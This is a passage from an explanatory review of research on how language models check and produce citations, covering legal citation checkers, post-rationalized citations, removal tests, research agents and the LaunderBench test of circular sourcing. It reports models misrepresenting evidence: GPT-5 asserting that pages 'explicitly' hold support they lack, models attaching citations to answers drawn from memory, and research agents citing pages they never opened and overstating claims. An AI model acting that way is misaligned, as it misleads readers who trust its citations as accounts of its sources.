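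In about two-thirds of its misses, GPT-5 wrote that the page "expressly" or "explicitly" contained the support. One paragraph cited *SEC v. Chenery*, a famous case about government agencies, for the words "in any particular manner". The lawyer had correctly cited page 462, but the experiment changed the citation to page 457, which does not contain those words. GPT-5 wrote that the page included "this exact language". It may have been drawing on its memory of the case.

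When GPT-5 wrongly accepted a citation for a quotation, the quoted words were missing from the page 92 percent of the time. Simple character matching would have caught those errors, so a developer can improve a checker by running that test first and passing only the remaining citations to a model.

*Is this Citation on Point?* also tested a longer prompt, which instructed the models to look for the quoted words on the page, to judge that page rather than the whole case, and not to claim that a page "expressly states" something unless it does. Recall on wrong pages in court opinions rose by 10 to 28 percentage points. With high reasoning, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 59.8 to 73.2 percent, but its false alarm rate also rose, from 13.1 to 19.5 percent. The paper concludes that the prompt made models "more skeptical overall, not more selective". This seems too harsh, since recall rose by more than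 false alarms for thirteen of the fourteen configurations on court opinions, and for eleven on briefs. The exception on opinions was Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false alarm rate tripled to 36.4 percent.

### When the claim is true but the page does not support it

Demir and Canbaz report much better results on their benchmark of claims written like explanatory parentheticals. They gave seven models the full text of recent decisions by New York's highest court and asked them to label 3,396 claims about the decisions as supported, contradicted or not found. Gemini 3 Flash Preview labelled 97 percent correctly, and only Llama 3.3 70B, at 81 percent, scored below 90. Gemini may have been helped by having also extracted the lawyers' parentheticals on which the claims were modelled. Demir and Canbaz do not report having lawyers check the labels.

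On average, the models wrongly labelled claims as supported 4.3 percent of the time when the decision contradicted them, but 15.4 percent of the time when it did not mention them. They did worst on claims that mentioned a relevant precedent the decision never cited, labelling only 72 percent of these correctly.

One claim described a case as an appeal from a conviction for "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision gave only the number of the traffic law the defendant had broken. Most of the models accepted the claim, apparently by drawing on outside information about what that law forbids. The benchmark counts this as an error because the words are not in the decision, though a lawyer might call the description fair. Whoever designs a test like this has to decide how much outside knowledge a reader may use. Rashkin and colleagues, for example, let their raters work out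 George Harrison's age from two dates.

The results of both legal experiments would make sense if models judge partly by whether a claim is true. Models nearly always notice when a claim contradicts the decision, but they notice less often when the claim is plausible and the decision doesn't address it. They did worst in the wrong-page experiment, where the claim is usually true, the case supports it, and only the page is wrong. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly, but it also fits GPT-5's confident remarks about *Chenery*.

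If this explanation is right, software is best at catching the errors that would mislead a reader most, such as a reversed holding. Citing the wrong page of the right case is a smaller fault, because a patient reader can still find the passage. In a long book or an archive, though, there may be no practical way to check the claim without the correct page. A checker that approves a page without finding the support there could also approve an unsupported claim for the same reason.

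Using several models may help. All seven misjudged only 8 of the 3,396 claims, and at least three misjudged 290, so most errors occurred in only one or two models. A majority vote would remove many of these errors, but it would be less effective against those that come from information the models share, such as the meaning of the traffic law.

Checkers can also be too strict. Zhang and Abernethy (2024), in *Detecting Reference Errors in Scientific Literature with Large Language Models*, tested older GPT models on 250 citations from journal articles, mostly in the natural sciences. Given the abstract and some excerpts from the cited paper, GPT-4o correctly rejected 87 percent of the unsupported citations but fully accepted only 35 percent of the supported ones. It usually rated the rest as partially supported.

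Many of these mistakes came from sentences that make several claims. One sentence mentioned South China, Greenland and Svalbard, and cited a paper only for its data from South China. GPT-4 Turbo marked the citation down because the paper didn't cover all three places. A scientist would probably have understood from the sentence which part the reference was for. Splitting such sentences into single claims, as the audit of Google's summaries did, helps only if the software assigns the reference to the right claim.

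GPT-4o caught slightly more of the bad citations when it saw only the title of the cited paper. It rejected 90 percent of the unsupported citations but fully accepted only 30 percent of the sound ones. It had no evidence to check, so a model can catch most bad citations simply by accepting few citations of any kind.

### The arithmetic of an imperfect checker

Suppose an editor uses GPT-5.4 with high reasoning to check 1,000 citations, 100 of which give the wrong page, and the model performs as it did on court opinions.

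Bad citations flagged = 100 × 59.8 percent ≈ 60

Good citations flagged = 900 × 13.1 percent ≈ 118

The editor receives 178 flags, and about two-thirds of them are false alarms. Of the 822 citations that passed, 40 are bad. This error rate of about 5 percent, compared with 10 percent among all the citations, is a useful improvement but far from a guarantee.

The next table compares this result with the longer prompt and with Claude Opus 4.6, using the same 1,000 citations.

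| Checker | Bad citations caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct | Bad citations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 60 | 118 | 34% | 40 |
| The same, with the longer prompt | 73 | 176 | 29% | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 37 | 50% | 63 |
| The same, with the longer prompt | 52 | 46 | 53% | 48 |

With the longer prompt, GPT-5.4 caught 13 more bad citations but raised 58 more false alarms. Whether the longer prompt is worth using depends on who reads the flags and how much harm a missed error would do. A law review with a staff of students might accept the extra false alarms, but a user who receives five false warnings for every two real ones will probably start to ignore them.

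The share of flags that are correct also depends on how many citations are bad, so automatic flags are less reliable in carefully prepared texts. If 250 of the 1,000 citations were bad, close to the rate that Cumberledge and colleagues estimated for history journals, about 60 percent of GPT-5.4's flags would be correct. If only 10 were bad, the checker would find 6 of them and raise 130 false alarms.

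An auditor who wants to know the overall error rate, and not which citations are wrong, can correct for these mistakes. The flagged share is made up of bad citations that the checker caught and good ones that it flagged wrongly:

flagged share = error rate × recall + (1 − error rate) × false-alarm rate

Solving for the error rate gives:

error rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

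In the example, the flagged share is 17.8 percent, so the error rate is (17.8 − 13.1) / (59.8 − 13.1), or 10 percent. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

The correction assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate are the same in the new text as in the test that measured them, and small differences matter. If the true error rate were 10 percent but the false-alarm rate in the new text were 15 percent, the formula would give an error rate of about 14 percent. Recall also depends on the kinds of error in the text. If half of the bad citations named an unrelated case, the checker would catch nearly all of those, and its overall recall would be about 80 percent. An auditor who still used 59.8 percent would again get an error rate of about 14 percent.

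Even if both rates were known exactly, chance would still leave the error rate estimated from 1,000 machine verdicts uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 15 percent. People who made no mistakes could reach the same precision by reading about 134 randomly chosen citations. Software can narrow this range by checking 100,000 citations, but a larger sample doesn't correct a wrong false-alarm rate. The auditor still needs people to label a sample from the text under audit and compare the checker's verdicts with their labels.

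In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature*, Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu used Gemini 1.5 Pro to check 2,898 citations of 100 highly cited medical papers. For each citation, their software picked out the citing sentence, found the five most relevant sentences in the cited paper, and asked the model whether the citation was accurate. The model marked 981 citations, or 34 percent, as erroneous.

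In an earlier test, the same procedure caught 113 of 220 known errors, or 51 percent. Because it missed about half the errors, the true error rate could be much higher than 34 percent, but that depends on the procedure's false-alarm rate, which Sarol and colleagues do not give in their summary of the project.

| If the false-alarm rate was | The true error rate would be |
|---|---|
| 10% | 58% |
| 20% | 44% |
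| 30% | 18% |

With false alarms at 30 percent, the result would be close to the 16.9 percent that Baethge and Jergas estimated from studies in which people did the checking. The known errors are themselves uncertain, because the people who labelled them had an agreement score of only 0.31 on whether a citation was accurate, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

Sarol and colleagues also report that 98 of the 100 papers had been cited incorrectly at least once. Each paper is cited about 29 times in the sample on average. If the checker wrongly flagged 10 percent of good citations, independently of one another, the chance that all 29 would pass is 0.9 to the 29th power, or about 5 percent. Around 95 of the 100 papers would therefore have at least one flag even if nobody had miscited them.

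## Does a citation show which source the model used?

Suppose a historian finds a sentence from an eighteenth-century letter in a modern biography and copies both the sentence and the biographer's footnote, which cites the letter in an archive. A student editor who ordered the letter would find the sentence there and approve the citation. The footnote still misleads readers, because the historian never saw the letter. Scholars expect one another to cite what they consulted, so the note should have read "quoted in" and named the biography. That would credit the biographer and show readers where a mistake could have been introduced. For example, the biographer might have left out the letter's next sentence even though it changes the meaning of the quotation, and the historian would not know.

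A language model can write an answer from what it learned in training, then cite a retrieved passage that happens to agree. The citation has support because a reader will find the claim in the passage, but it lacks faithfulness because the model did not get the claim from there.

### Two properties that look the same on the page

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, drew this distinction for AI citations. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, refers to systems that retrieve documents before they write.) In their example, a model has to name the capital of Germany. Document 1 contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and document 2 praises Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and adds a citation, which could have come about in four different ways.

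| | The model relied on the cited document | The model answered from memory |
|---|---|---|
| The document supports the answer | It took "Berlin" from document 1 and cites it | It knew the answer and cites document 1 because it agrees |
| The document does not support the answer | It cites a document that influenced the answer but does not contain it | It knew the answer and cites document 2 because the word "Berlin" appears there |

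A model that took its answer from the cited document and a model that produced it from its training would write the same sentence with the same citation, so readers cannot tell them apart by checking the answer against its sources. Wallat and colleagues call the second model's behaviour post-rationalization.

Under one definition, a citation is faithful if the model received the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. Citation recall and precision scores test only for support. When a separate program adds citations to a finished answer, they fail the causal condition by design. Citations that the model writes as it generates the answer may be faithful, but confirming this requires an experiment.

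### Altering the passages

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran such an experiment on six open models. They gave each model 800 factual questions with five retrieved passages per question, then looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the passages and the answer. They replaced that number with a false one throughout the passages, including the titles, and asked the question again. If the model now gave the false number, it had used the passages, but if it repeated the true number, that number must have come from its training, because it was no longer in the input.

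One question was who plays Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, a film from 1977. The altered passages dated the film to 1952, but Qwen2.5-7B still wrote "1977" and cited three of them.

The table gives the results. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of adjustable numbers.

| Model | Claims answered from memory | Share of those claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% (6 of 498) | 17% |
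| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% (27 of 417) | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% (38 of 456) | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% (35 of 426) | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% (56 of 420) | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% (70 of 446) | 94% |

The four larger models attached citations to 89 to 100 percent of the claims they made from memory, about as often as to claims they took from the passages. Readers therefore can't tell from the presence of these models' citations whether a claim came from the passages or from memory. The two smallest models cited both kinds of claim much less often.

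The rates depend heavily on how far the false number is from the true one. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6 percent of the time. When they moved dates by 120 to 200 years, it did so 16.3 percent of the time. Rejecting a nineteenth-century date for a film is reasonable, and Abbas and colleagues accept that they are partly measuring resistance to contradicting evidence. An early version of the test also left the true number in some passage titles, where the models could read it. Correcting this roughly halved the rates.

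Qwen2.5-14B questioned the passages it cited in about a quarter of its answers, as a careful scholar would, while the other models almost never did. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the altered date of 2029, cited the passages, and warned that "this could be an error in the provided information".

These percentages don't estimate how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the tested numbers without any passages, yet in 191 of those cases it followed the altered passages. When the passages are unaltered, the model's memory and the documents give the same number, so the test can't show which one the model used. The test also changes every passage at once, so it separates memory from documents but doesn't show whether the model used the passage it cited or the one next to it.

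Abbas and colleagues also conclude that support checking cannot detect the problem, because small entailment models, which judge whether a passage implies a sentence, could not pick out the claims made from memory. The conclusion is sound for ordinary passages, where the remembered answer and the cited page agree, but their experiment is poor evidence for it because the altered passages contradicted the remembered answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage lacked the claimed number in all 35 cases. A good support checker should have flagged most of them, since the models in the legal experiments usually detected when a decision contradicted a claim.

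### What prompts a model to cite

If a model can answer from memory and still cite a source, something other than the answer's origin must prompt the citation. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for this cause inside Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the highest rate in the table. They used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal computation from one run into another.

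They asked the model for the capital of Uganda twice. In one run the prompt included the sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and in the other it included an unrelated sentence. After writing "Kampala", the model usually opened a citation bracket in the first run and ended the sentence in the second. Van Dort and Heuss then copied activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes for each word, from the relevant run into the unrelated one. They scored how much of the citing behaviour came back:

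score = (preference after patching − preference in the unrelated run) / (preference in the relevant run − preference in the unrelated run)

"Preference" is how strongly the model favours a bracket over a full stop. If preference were 4 in the relevant run, −2 in the unrelated run and 1 after patching, the score would be (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or 0.5, so the transplanted numbers would account for half the difference between the two runs.

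The word "Uganda" in the question was one of the most important places. Although the question was identical in both runs, replacing the activations at that one word was enough to restore or break the citation. The activations at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the model marks a name in the question when the same name appears in the document, and that the mark prompts later parts of the network to cite. When they amplified the components involved by 20 percent, the model supplied more than 90 percent of the citations it had been missing, and its answers hardly changed.

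This suggests that citing runs partly in parallel with answering and relies on cues as shallow as a matching name. The evidence comes from one fairly small model and mainly from prompts with a single one-sentence document. The unrelated sentences were about other subjects, so matching names was usually enough to do the task well. A harder test would include a document about Uganda that never mentions its capital. Van Dort and Heuss also did not trace how the model produces its answers, so citing and answering may overlap more than they appear to.

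Citations also follow surface wording in experiments that examine only a model's output. Wallat and colleagues copied a few words from a model's cited answer into another passage and asked again. The model, Command R+, cited the altered passage in 12 percent of cases when the passage was random, and in 57 percent when it was relevant but previously uncited. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with better controls on Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When they pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the summary instead, although the article was still available.

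This happened for about one claim in seven on two sets of questions about Wikipedia, one in eleven on a third, and only 3 percent on a set drawn from other web pages. In one variant, Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in its new answer 79 to 90 percent of the time, but it did so 100 percent of the time without the planted words, so they don't explain the high rate.

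They also acknowledge a more innocent explanation for the main result. The doctored passage does contain the planted words, so a model told to answer from the passages may just be citing a place where those words occur. Either way, if pasting four words into a passage can change which passage the model cites, the citation is weak evidence of where the answer came from.

### Removing sources, step by step

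A more direct way to find out whether a source mattered is to take it away. The simplest version, called leave-one-out, has four steps:

1. Give the model the question and all the passages, and record its answer and how probable the model considers it.
2. Remove one passage and measure the probability of the same answer again.
3. Put the passage back and repeat with each of the others.
4. Compare the drops. A large drop means that the answer depended on the missing passage.

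Suppose we ask two models when George Harrison's album *Wonderwall Music* came out. Passage A, from a music encyclopedia, gives November 1968. Passage B, from an obituary, gives 1968. Passage C describes his guitar playing. Both models answer "1968" and cite A, and the test produces these (invented) probabilities for the answer.

| Passages supplied | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 95% | 95% |
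| B and C | 94% | 94% |
| A and C | 94% | 94% |
| A and B | 95% | 95% |
| C only | 20% | 93% |

Each model loses one percentage point when A is removed, so leave-one-out suggests that neither used the source it cited. This is misleading for model X, which needs either A or B, so its dependence appears only when both are missing. Model Y needs neither, because it has memorized the date. *MaxShapley* (2025) points out that leave-one-out gives too little credit to sources with the same evidence, and *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that documents retrieved for a single query tend to overlap. Cases like model X's are therefore likely to be common.

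One remedy is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages the effect of adding a passage over every possible order. For model X, adding A raises the probability from 20 to 94 percent if B is absent, and from 94 to 95 percent if B is present. A therefore gets (74 + 1) / 2, or 37.5 points. B gets the same, and C gets none. This divides the credit fairly, but it can't show which passage model X took the date from. It also requires testing every combination of passages, which means 8 tests for three passages and 1,024 for ten.

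Model Y's last row shows that the model could have answered from memory, but not that it did so when it had A and B. Altering A and B to give 1971 would be more informative, because the answer would then depend on whether the model used its memory or the passages.

### What removal has found so far

Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, combine removal with a citation check and sort every retrieved document into one of four classes: cited and influential, cited but weak, uncited but influential, or neither. They compare the wording and citations of the answer generated after removal with those of the original. In their worked example, the model was asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It answered correctly and cited exactly the two articles it should have. By the removal test, only one of those two articles was influential, while seven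 of the eight uncited documents were.

The example illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it. The influence scores averaged 0.97 on a scale that ends at 1, so even the lowest of the ten must have been at least 0.65. Removing any document, even one labelled weak, changed most of the answer's wording or its citations. "Weak" only means that the document scored below a threshold set partly by the median for that question. A rephrased answer with the same meaning would also count as a change. Faizan and Alharthi switched removal off for their full run of 7,405 questions to save computing time, so they can't say how common such gaps are.

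In *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence from three models that accept video, audio and documents. They keep the model's answer fixed, replace part of the input with black frames, silence or blank text of the same length, and measure how much less probable the answer becomes. They subtract the effect of replacing the same amount of input chosen at random. This lets them compare the evidence a model cites with the evidence that influences its answer. OmniTrace finds the influential parts with little computation by using the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next word.

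With Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, hiding the parts of audio clips that OmniTrace picked did 3.1 times as much damage as hiding the parts the model cited. The ratio was 1.7 for documents and about 1 for video. Of the 120 audio answers that cited a time span, 32 only repeated the sample span from the instructions. Asking for citations also lowered the model's accuracy on video questions from 72.3 to 55.3 percent, so the request can change the behaviour that the citations are meant to document.

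However, the video seconds and document passages that MiniCPM-o 4.5 itself cited mattered more than the ones OmniTrace picked. How well a citation reflects what the model used seems to depend on the model and the kind of source, so a developer would have to measure it separately for each.

### Who needs faithful citations?

A reader who finds the claim on the cited page has the evidence a footnote is meant to provide. That evidence is just as good if the model produced the answer from memory and found the page later, much as a note Ranke added afterwards could still be a good test of his text. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) take a similar view in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. For answering questions and checking facts, they ask only for sources that support the output. They also want to know which training documents influenced the output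 when the aim is to debug a model or find out what it has memorized.

This argument assumes that the reader opens the cited page. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants checked the citations of fewer than one answer in ten. When they didn't check, they took the citation as a statement about where the answer came from, so an unfaithful citation would mislead them even if the claim were true.

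A reader who opens the cited page may still not learn that other sources disagree with it. Suppose a search returns ten pages, six of which give one date for a battle and four another. A model that remembers the first date can cite any of the six, and a reader who opens that page won't see the other date. Citing the page the model actually used would not solve this, because the model might have relied on that page and ignored the other nine. The reader needs a note of the contrary sources, as in the critical apparatus of a scholarly edition.

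An auditor who wants to predict the next error has a stronger reason to care which source the model used. A shop's assistant might answer questions from policy documents that allow refunds within 30 days. It says "30 days" and cites the right page, so every support check passes. If the shop then changes the limit to 14 days, an assistant that read the page will give the new limit, but one that relied on its memory may keep saying 30 and citing the page. Support checks before the change could not have distinguished the two, but a test that altered the page could have. The results from Abbas and colleagues can be read as measuring how often a model ignores an update to its documents. When the change was small, Qwen2.5-7B ignored it 4.6 percent of the time and Qwen2.5-14B ignored it 8.5 percent of the time.

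After the change, a support check on each new answer could catch the error, because the cited page would no longer match the answer. An organization that reliably checks every answer can therefore manage without measuring faithfulness, but one that checks only a sample and trusts the rest on that basis needs to measure it.

Faithfulness tests are not yet good enough to label individual sentences. Abbas and colleagues built a detector that compares how confident a model is with and without the passages it was given. At best, 45 percent of the claims it flagged came from the model's memory. If a missed claim is as bad as a false flag, at least half of the flags must be correct for flagging to be worthwhile. If a missed claim is three times as bad, a quarter is enough, but even then the gains were substantial for only one of the six models. For now, the tests are more useful for choosing which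 system to use.

### Records of the work and checks on the result

Most of the scholarly routines, including pinpoint citations, citation signals and parentheticals, concern the finished text. Law-review students check the citations in a completed article, so an author who copied every reference from another book would pass if the references were sound. A critical apparatus likewise lets readers test an editor's decision without knowing how the editor reached it.

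Research notes and archived drafts are evidence of how a text was written. Ranke's two-column notebook shows which passages he compared, and successive drafts can show whether a source entered before or after the claim it supports. Jing's process log would serve the same purpose for scholarship written with AI. For a model, the closest equivalent of research notes is a log of its searches, the pages it opened and the text it received. Such a log can prove that the model did not use a page it never received, but not that it relied on a page it did receive. Unlike Ranke, a model can be run again, so an auditor can investigate that reliance by altering the page and repeating the run.

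An agent's log can show whether it opened the pages it cited. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined the logs of agents that search the web and write long reports. GPT Luna 5.6 opened 95 of the 496 pages it cited, or 19 percent, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458, or 2 percent. In about two-thirds of its reports, each agent opened none of the pages it cited. Luna worked almost entirely from search-result excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, like a scholar who cites a book after reading a few lines in an online preview. The excerpt may well contain the claim, but the agent never sees any qualification that appears later in the source.

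Singha Roy and colleagues also tested whether agents overstate less when they read more of their sources. An LLM judge flagged claims that were clearly more decisive than the cited documents justified. It flagged 29 percent of the main claims in Luna's original reports and 61 percent in Sonnet's. When the agents received the full text of the pages they had cited, the figures fell only to 23 and 51 percent. When they were also told to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, the figures fell to 12 and 25 percent.

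## Can models judge whether sources are independent and still authoritative?

A search for the melting point of Karneth bronze returns five web pages. Four of them, a metals encyclopedia, a trade newspaper and two reference sites, give 924 °C as an established figure and cite the fifth, a blog by someone who melts scrap in a garage furnace. The blogger "never got a clean thermometer reading" and calls the number a hunch. A support checker would approve a citation to any of the four. A historian would set them aside, as an editor sets aside copies of a manuscript that survives, and treat the figure as one person's guess.

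Karneth bronze does not exist. It comes from *LaunderBench*, a November 2026 test of whether models notice that their sources share an origin.

### One guess, repeated

The test has 100 cases like this in 20 subject areas. Every claim is about something invented, so a model can't rely on memory and has to judge the pages. Each page shows its web address and which of the other pages it cites. The pages may form a single chain, all cite the origin directly, or form two chains that look separate but lead back to the same origin. The origins are forum guesses, bloggers' hunches, unsourced wiki edits, content-farm articles, and fiction or satire that later pages repeated as fact.

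A model could score well on these cases by distrusting everything, so 96 of them have a matched control in which the same claim rests on at least two independent primary records. For the bronze, these records include a laboratory report and a certified registry entry. The model has to answer the question and state how well established the answer is. An LLM judge decides whether the answer presents the claim as established. Five people also labelled 72 answers, and the judge always agreed with their majority on that point.

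| Model | Weak-origin claims called established | Well-sourced claims called established |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | 53% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% |
| o3 | 5% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% |
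| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% |

GPT-4o-mini accepted nearly everything, while the five models at the bottom rejected the guesses and accepted most of the good evidence. In another version, one page carried an editor's note that the figure came from a single unsupported source, and no model called more than 4 percent of the claims established. Even the models that had accepted the most responded to this warning, but they did not identify the problem without it. When the six worst models wrongly called a claim established, they cited agreement among several sources in 79 percent of their answers.

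### Changing only the links

The successful models may have relied on a blogger's admission of guessing rather than tracing the citations. *LaunderBench* therefore includes a stricter test of 100 pairs, in which every page has the same neutral style and the two versions of a pair differ in only two links. All the pages lead back to one origin in one version and to two independent origins in the other.

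GPT-4o called the claim established in all 100 cases of both kinds. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash also accepted at least 98 of each. The other eight models gave these results:

| Model | Called established, shared origin | Called established, two independent origins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| o3 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89 | 100 |
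| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72 | 66 |
| Qwen3-30B | 76 | 69 |

Only GPT-5.5, o3, Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was tested separately, changed their answers decisively because of the links. Gemini accepted 18 shared-origin claims and 99 independent ones. Haiku and Sonnet had looked as careful as GPT-5.5 in the main test, but they accepted most of the shared-origin claims when no page included an admission of guessing. From the main test alone, a developer would have concluded that Haiku and Sonnet could judge whether sources were independent, which they mostly can't.

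Models can also read the links correctly without acting on them. When asked, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the single origin in 84 of the 100 shared-origin cases, yet it called the claim established in 98 of the 100. In another exercise, models had to say whether each person in a chain of retellings had seen an event, heard about it from a witness, or heard about it from someone who had not been there. GPT-4o made no mistakes when the chains were described in prose, but when it received the same chains as lists of links, it labelled 29 of 60 second-hand reports as coming straight from a witness.

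### How a correct diagnosis gets lost

Many research systems have one model read the sources and another write the answer from the first model's summary. *LaunderBench* imitates this arrangement. When GPT-4o had to fill in a field describing where a claim came from, it marked 97 of the 100 weak cases as circular or resting on one unverified source. But when it wrote a short prose summary and then answered from that summary alone, it called the claim established in 76 of the 100 cases. With its own label attached to the summary, it did so in the 3 cases it had labelled wrongly.

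GPT-4o-mini gained much less from its own labels, because only 23 of them were right. But with labels from Opus, four cheaper OpenAI models accepted all of the well-sourced claims and none of the weak ones. Writing the label as a plain English sentence worked as well as putting it in a data field, as long as no model rewrote the sentence.

This means a system can use one capable model to judge the sources and pass its verdict to the other models, but that model's mistakes become more serious. In one run, a weaker model labelled 41 guesses as independently confirmed, and the models that relied on its labels called between 39 and 41 claims established. The labels also had no option for one genuine source that other pages repeat, a situation historians meet constantly.

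### Invented cases and real ones

The error rates varied with the model that wrote the scenarios, so they don't estimate how often models make these errors on the web. The five OpenAI and Google models with high error rates averaged 67 percent on the original scenarios, which Opus wrote. They averaged 31 percent on new scenarios written by o3 and 39 percent on new scenarios written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The five models with the lowest error rates made no errors on either new set, so the division between models with low and high error rates is more reliable than any particular rate.

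*LaunderBench* also includes 20 real cases of circular reporting, among them the "Brazilian aardvark", a made-up name for the coati that spread from Wikipedia. Given only pages that repeated the claims, GPT-4o-mini presented 12 of the 20 claims as established and Opus presented 1. For ten of the cases, *LaunderBench* also tested the models with the old, unsourced Wikipedia revision in which the claim first appeared. GPT-4o-mini still accepted seven of the ten claims, treating the origin of the error as another source that agreed. In six of the ten cases, the Wikipedia article had later cited pages that repeated its own claim. These examples are more realistic than Karneth bronze, but a model may do well on them because it remembers the hoax.

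The main test is easier for models than real research in two other ways. Every page shows which pages it cites, whereas real websites often copy without acknowledgement. Each handoff concerns a single claim, while a research report may contain hundreds of claims with different histories.

### When repetition persuades

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested repetition without visible links. Naphade took a random sample of 200 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and gave a model up to ten passages that contradicted its initial answer to each. The passages either came from different web pages or were rewordings of a single passage. A rational reader should find passages by ten different authors more convincing than ten rewordings of one author's passage.

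All four models changed their answers more often after reading the rewordings than after reading distinct passages. A Gemini 2.5 model did so 75.6 percent of the time with rewordings and 63.7 percent with distinct passages. Qwen3-32B had the smallest gap, at 73.7 and 67.3 percent. With 200 questions, a gap of that size could be chance, though the difference was in the same direction for all four models. Naphade also did not match the passages for strength, so some of the distinct ones may have been less persuasive.

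For Llama-3.1-70B, distinct passages changed more answers than rewordings did when there were only one or two passages, but rewordings overtook them as the number grew. The advantage of repetition also weakened when the model started with one passage on each side of the question. Llama then gave distinct passages more weight, although some smaller models still gave more weight to repetition. Naphade recommends removing duplicates and deliberately retrieving dissenting sources. The dissenting sources would serve part of the purpose of a critical apparatus.

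### Finding copies without links

Exact duplicates are easy to remove, but a copyist may change the wording. Database researchers faced this problem well before language models. In 2009, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava showed in *Integrating Conflicting Data* how copied data can defeat a majority vote and how shared errors can reveal the copying. In their example, five sources list where five computer scientists work. Only source 1 is entirely correct, and sources 4 and 5 copy from source 3, making one copying error.

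| Source | Stonebraker | DeWitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MIT | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | UC Irvine | Google |
| 2 | Berkeley | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | AT&T | Google |
| 3 | MIT | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington |
| 4 | MIT | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington |
| 5 | Microsoft | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington |

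A majority vote gets DeWitt, Carey and Halevy wrong. Counting sources 3, 4 and 5 as one corrects DeWitt and Halevy but leaves a three-way tie for Carey. The method breaks the tie in favour of source 1 because that source has been right most often.

The method detects copying by turning the textual editor's reasoning about shared errors into numbers. With the settings Dong and colleagues used in their main test on real data, the odds that two sources are connected start at 1 to 4. Each shared error multiplies the odds by about 400, each shared correct answer multiplies them by 1.2, and each disagreement divides them by 5.

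Sources 3 and 4 (three shared errors, two shared correct answers): 1/4 × 400³ × 1.2² ≈ 23 million to 1

Sources 1 and 2 (three shared correct answers, two disagreements): 1/4 × 1.2³ ÷ 5² ≈ 1 to 58

The calculation requires knowing which answers are wrong, which the vote was supposed to determine. The software therefore starts with estimates of the true answers, uses them to estimate which sources copied, gives copied votes less weight, and repeats the process with the updated answers until the results stop changing.

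Dong and colleagues tried this on 24,364 listings from 877 online bookshops, which often disagreed about who had written a book. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A majority vote gave the right authors for 71 percent. Allowing for copying raised this to 83 percent, and also allowing for each shop's accuracy and for similar spellings raised it to 89 percent. In a simulation with many copiers, weighting sources by accuracy while ignoring copying did worse than a simple vote, because the copiers agreed with one another and so looked accurate.

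The method works because bookshops list many books, so the software has many chances to find a shared mistake. Five articles about one claim offer far fewer, although software could compare their other details. A shared mistake is also weaker evidence of copying when it is a common misconception, since two writers can pick it up separately. The method is easier to fool when somebody carefully plants a single falsehood. In one simulation, a source that was right about everything else and three others that mostly copied it got a false value accepted against 25 other sources.

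### Claims stronger than their evidence

An independent source may still support only a weaker claim than the one that cites it. In the study of research agents by Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, an LLM judge flagged many claims for being more decisive than their sources. In *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such judges reliably notice this kind of overstatement. Their benchmark, ForceBench, has 198 pairs of claims. The claims in each pair cite the same passage, but one fits the evidence and the other slightly overstates it.

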